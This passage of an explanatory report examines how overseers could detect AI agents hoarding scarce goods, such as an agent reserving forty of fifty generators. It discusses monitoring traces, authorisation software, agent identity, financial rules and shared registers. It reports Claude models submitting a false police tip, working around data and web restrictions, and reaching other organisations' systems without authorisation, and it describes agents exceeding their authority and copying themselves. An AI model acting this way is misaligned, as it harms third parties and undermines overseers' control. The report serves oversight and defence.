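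The agent's own list of its holdings can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with parts of a trading agent, including its record of its portfolio. Small changes led the agent to concentrate its money in very few assets without triggering any risk controls. A firm should therefore count its generators from the yards' confirmations rather than the agent's list.

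In another design in the survey, the agent can only propose a trade, and separate software checks the agent's authority before issuing a one-time code for that trade. In tests, this software let through all eight legitimate trades and none of the 36 unauthorised ones. An agent that only had the rules in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36. The software would still approve forty legitimate $200 purchases unless the firm also had it keep a running count of generators.

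### Traces that outsiders could see

If the operator is not looking, somebody outside the firm might notice. Bollinger and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (gathering evidence from public sources). They identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. The table applies five of them to the generators.

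| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value | In the generator case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing far more than the task requires | High | High | 40 rights for a need of three |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium | Forty small fees, if the buyer publishes its spending |
| Plausible explanations that hide the scale of what the system is doing | Medium | High | Forty separate "precautions" |
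| Network traffic to AI providers | Medium | High | Shows that an agent is running, but not what it buys |
| Activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low | Nothing, if the agent buys one right every two days |

The ratings are expert judgements. Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed incident against which to validate the traces, so the detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. They also say that open sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most useful records are private.

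Doing far more than a task requires is the behavior closest to accumulation, but an observer can recognize it only by knowing what the task requires. A public hospital might publish enough about its spending and buildings for a journalist to judge whether an agent did more than it needed to, but a private firm usually would not.

The operator has the information but may stop using it. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, people check the agents' work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done in total. By the time an agent acquires its 23rd generator right, the manager who read the first few receipts may have stopped opening them.

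### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

Even a developer with full records of its own tests can be slow to notice a small action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

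In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a police form to say it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the tip's date as July 18. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7.

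That was 81 days later. An agent that bought one generator right every two days could have collected all forty in that time. Some of the delay may have come after Anthropic discovered the tip, so it went unnoticed for at most 81 days. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their system had marked the tip as spam, which prevented any harm but did not reveal that an AI system had sent it.

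The test instructions banned making purchases, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. A free reservation involves submitting a form but no purchase, so similar rules might allow one, at least where the booking form asked for no personal data.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real one. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic did not discover the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

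Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A developer can therefore search an enormous number of records once it knows what to look for. Accumulation would be harder to find this way, because words such as "reserve" and "deposit" appear in many ordinary conversations. A reviewer that judged each transcript separately would also see only one harmless $200 booking at a time. The developer would have to extract the bookings, group them by customer and event, and add them up.

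These were Anthropic's own tests and internal work, where it could read everything. Developers may have promised business customers not to keep or read their data, and they cannot see what a model does on someone else's computers. Governments are starting to ask for more information. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

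### Whose agent it was

Suppose the firm runs ten purchasing agents, and each reserves four generators. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates two kinds of identity that an investigator would have to consider. "Thin" identity connects an action to a responsible person, much as banks verify their customers. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another.

Thin identity is enough to count the forty generators, because all ten agents belong to the same firm. The firm would need thick identity to work out which agent to correct, and this can be hard to establish because one agent may consist of many copies running on several models, some of which may be gone before anyone investigates. In a fictional example by Arbel and colleagues, an agent creates seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. When the FBI arrives three months later, nobody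 can establish which AI system authorised the illegal part.

One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp's contracts would be valid only with a digital certificate, so a rental yard could check which A-corp had reserved a generator and trace that company's owners. One person might still own many A-corps, so a monitor would have to add up the holdings of all A-corps with the same owner.

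Adding up bookings by owner would still miss copies of one model that act alike for different firms. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. To detect this, a monitor would need to know which model made each booking as well as who owned the agent.

### What supervisors expect

US bank regulators have left AI agents out of their main guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and monitor the models they rely on. Ren and colleagues explain that the new guidance, SR 26-2, replaced the previous version on April 17, 2026. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must therefore manage their agents under broader rules on risk.

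Other US rules cover part of the gap. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in December 2025 about agents that act beyond the user's authority, and it expects firms to test and monitor their agents. Brokers must store their electronic records so that nobody can secretly change or delete them, but this rule applies to the firm's books. Ren and colleagues consider it unsettled whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records that a firm must keep.

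European regulators are more explicit about who is responsible. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority said that an investment firm remains fully responsible for trading algorithms it gets from others, and that expectations for governance and explainability extend to AI. EU rules already require these firms to check orders before trading, monitor algorithms in real time and be able to shut them off.

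The EU's AI Act goes further on logs, requiring high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and firms to keep the logs for at least six months. But trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Six months may also be too short. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the record of the January incident would have been gone by August.

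The UK has no separate rules for AI agents in finance. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor defended rules that apply to any technology. Breeden wrote in April that financial firms did not yet seem to be using agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could rise quickly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

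The AI Act covers every industry, but the other rules and plans concern financial firms and would not cover a manufacturer whose agent reserves generators. The Act's logging duty would apply to that agent only if it counted as a high-risk system.

### A shared register

If twenty firms each ran a copy of the same model, and each copy reserved two generators, every firm's ledger would look normal, but a shared register of agents' holdings could reveal the total of forty. Each entry would need to list the item, place, dates, quantity, owner and model.

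Such a register would be intrusive if it covered everything agents reserve. People's agents will book hotel rooms and medical appointments, so the entries would show where people planned to travel and what illnesses they might have. Replacing names with codes would help only if someone kept the method secret. If the code came from a public formula applied to a company's registration number, anyone could run the formula on every registered company and match the results to the codes in the register.

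Businesses would object too. Disney could not have bought its land in Florida so cheaply if its options had appeared in a public register. A public register would also help an accumulator by showing how much of a supply was left and which hospitals had reserved none. But a confidential register would depend on its staff to notice what competitors might otherwise have noticed. Other traders spotted GreenHat's dangerous positions only because the grid operator published data.

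Reporting also takes time. If each booking took two minutes to report, a hotel group with 100,000 bookings a year would spend more than 3,300 hours a year reporting them. Software could greatly reduce this for a large group, but a rental yard with six generators might keep its bookings in a notebook and have to report them by hand.

Exempting small holdings would reduce these burdens, but it would leave out the case where a register is most needed. A rule that applied only to buyers with more than 10% of a region's supply would cover the agent with forty rights and the group of hospitals with twenty, but not the twenty firms with two generators each. The model's developer might fill this gap by publishing weekly totals, such as the number of generators its model had reserved in each region, without naming customers. The developer could count only reservations that passed through its own servers,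 and would have to analyse its customers' data to do so.

For a few critical goods, it may be easier to register the supply than the buyers. The region has only 50 generators, so each yard could report weekly how many of its machines were reserved for the winter, without naming customers. If the total rose from 10 to 50 during a mild October, the local authority would know something unusual was happening. It wouldn't know whether one agent or forty careful households had made the bookings, but it could then ask the yards for names, months before anyone needed the generators.
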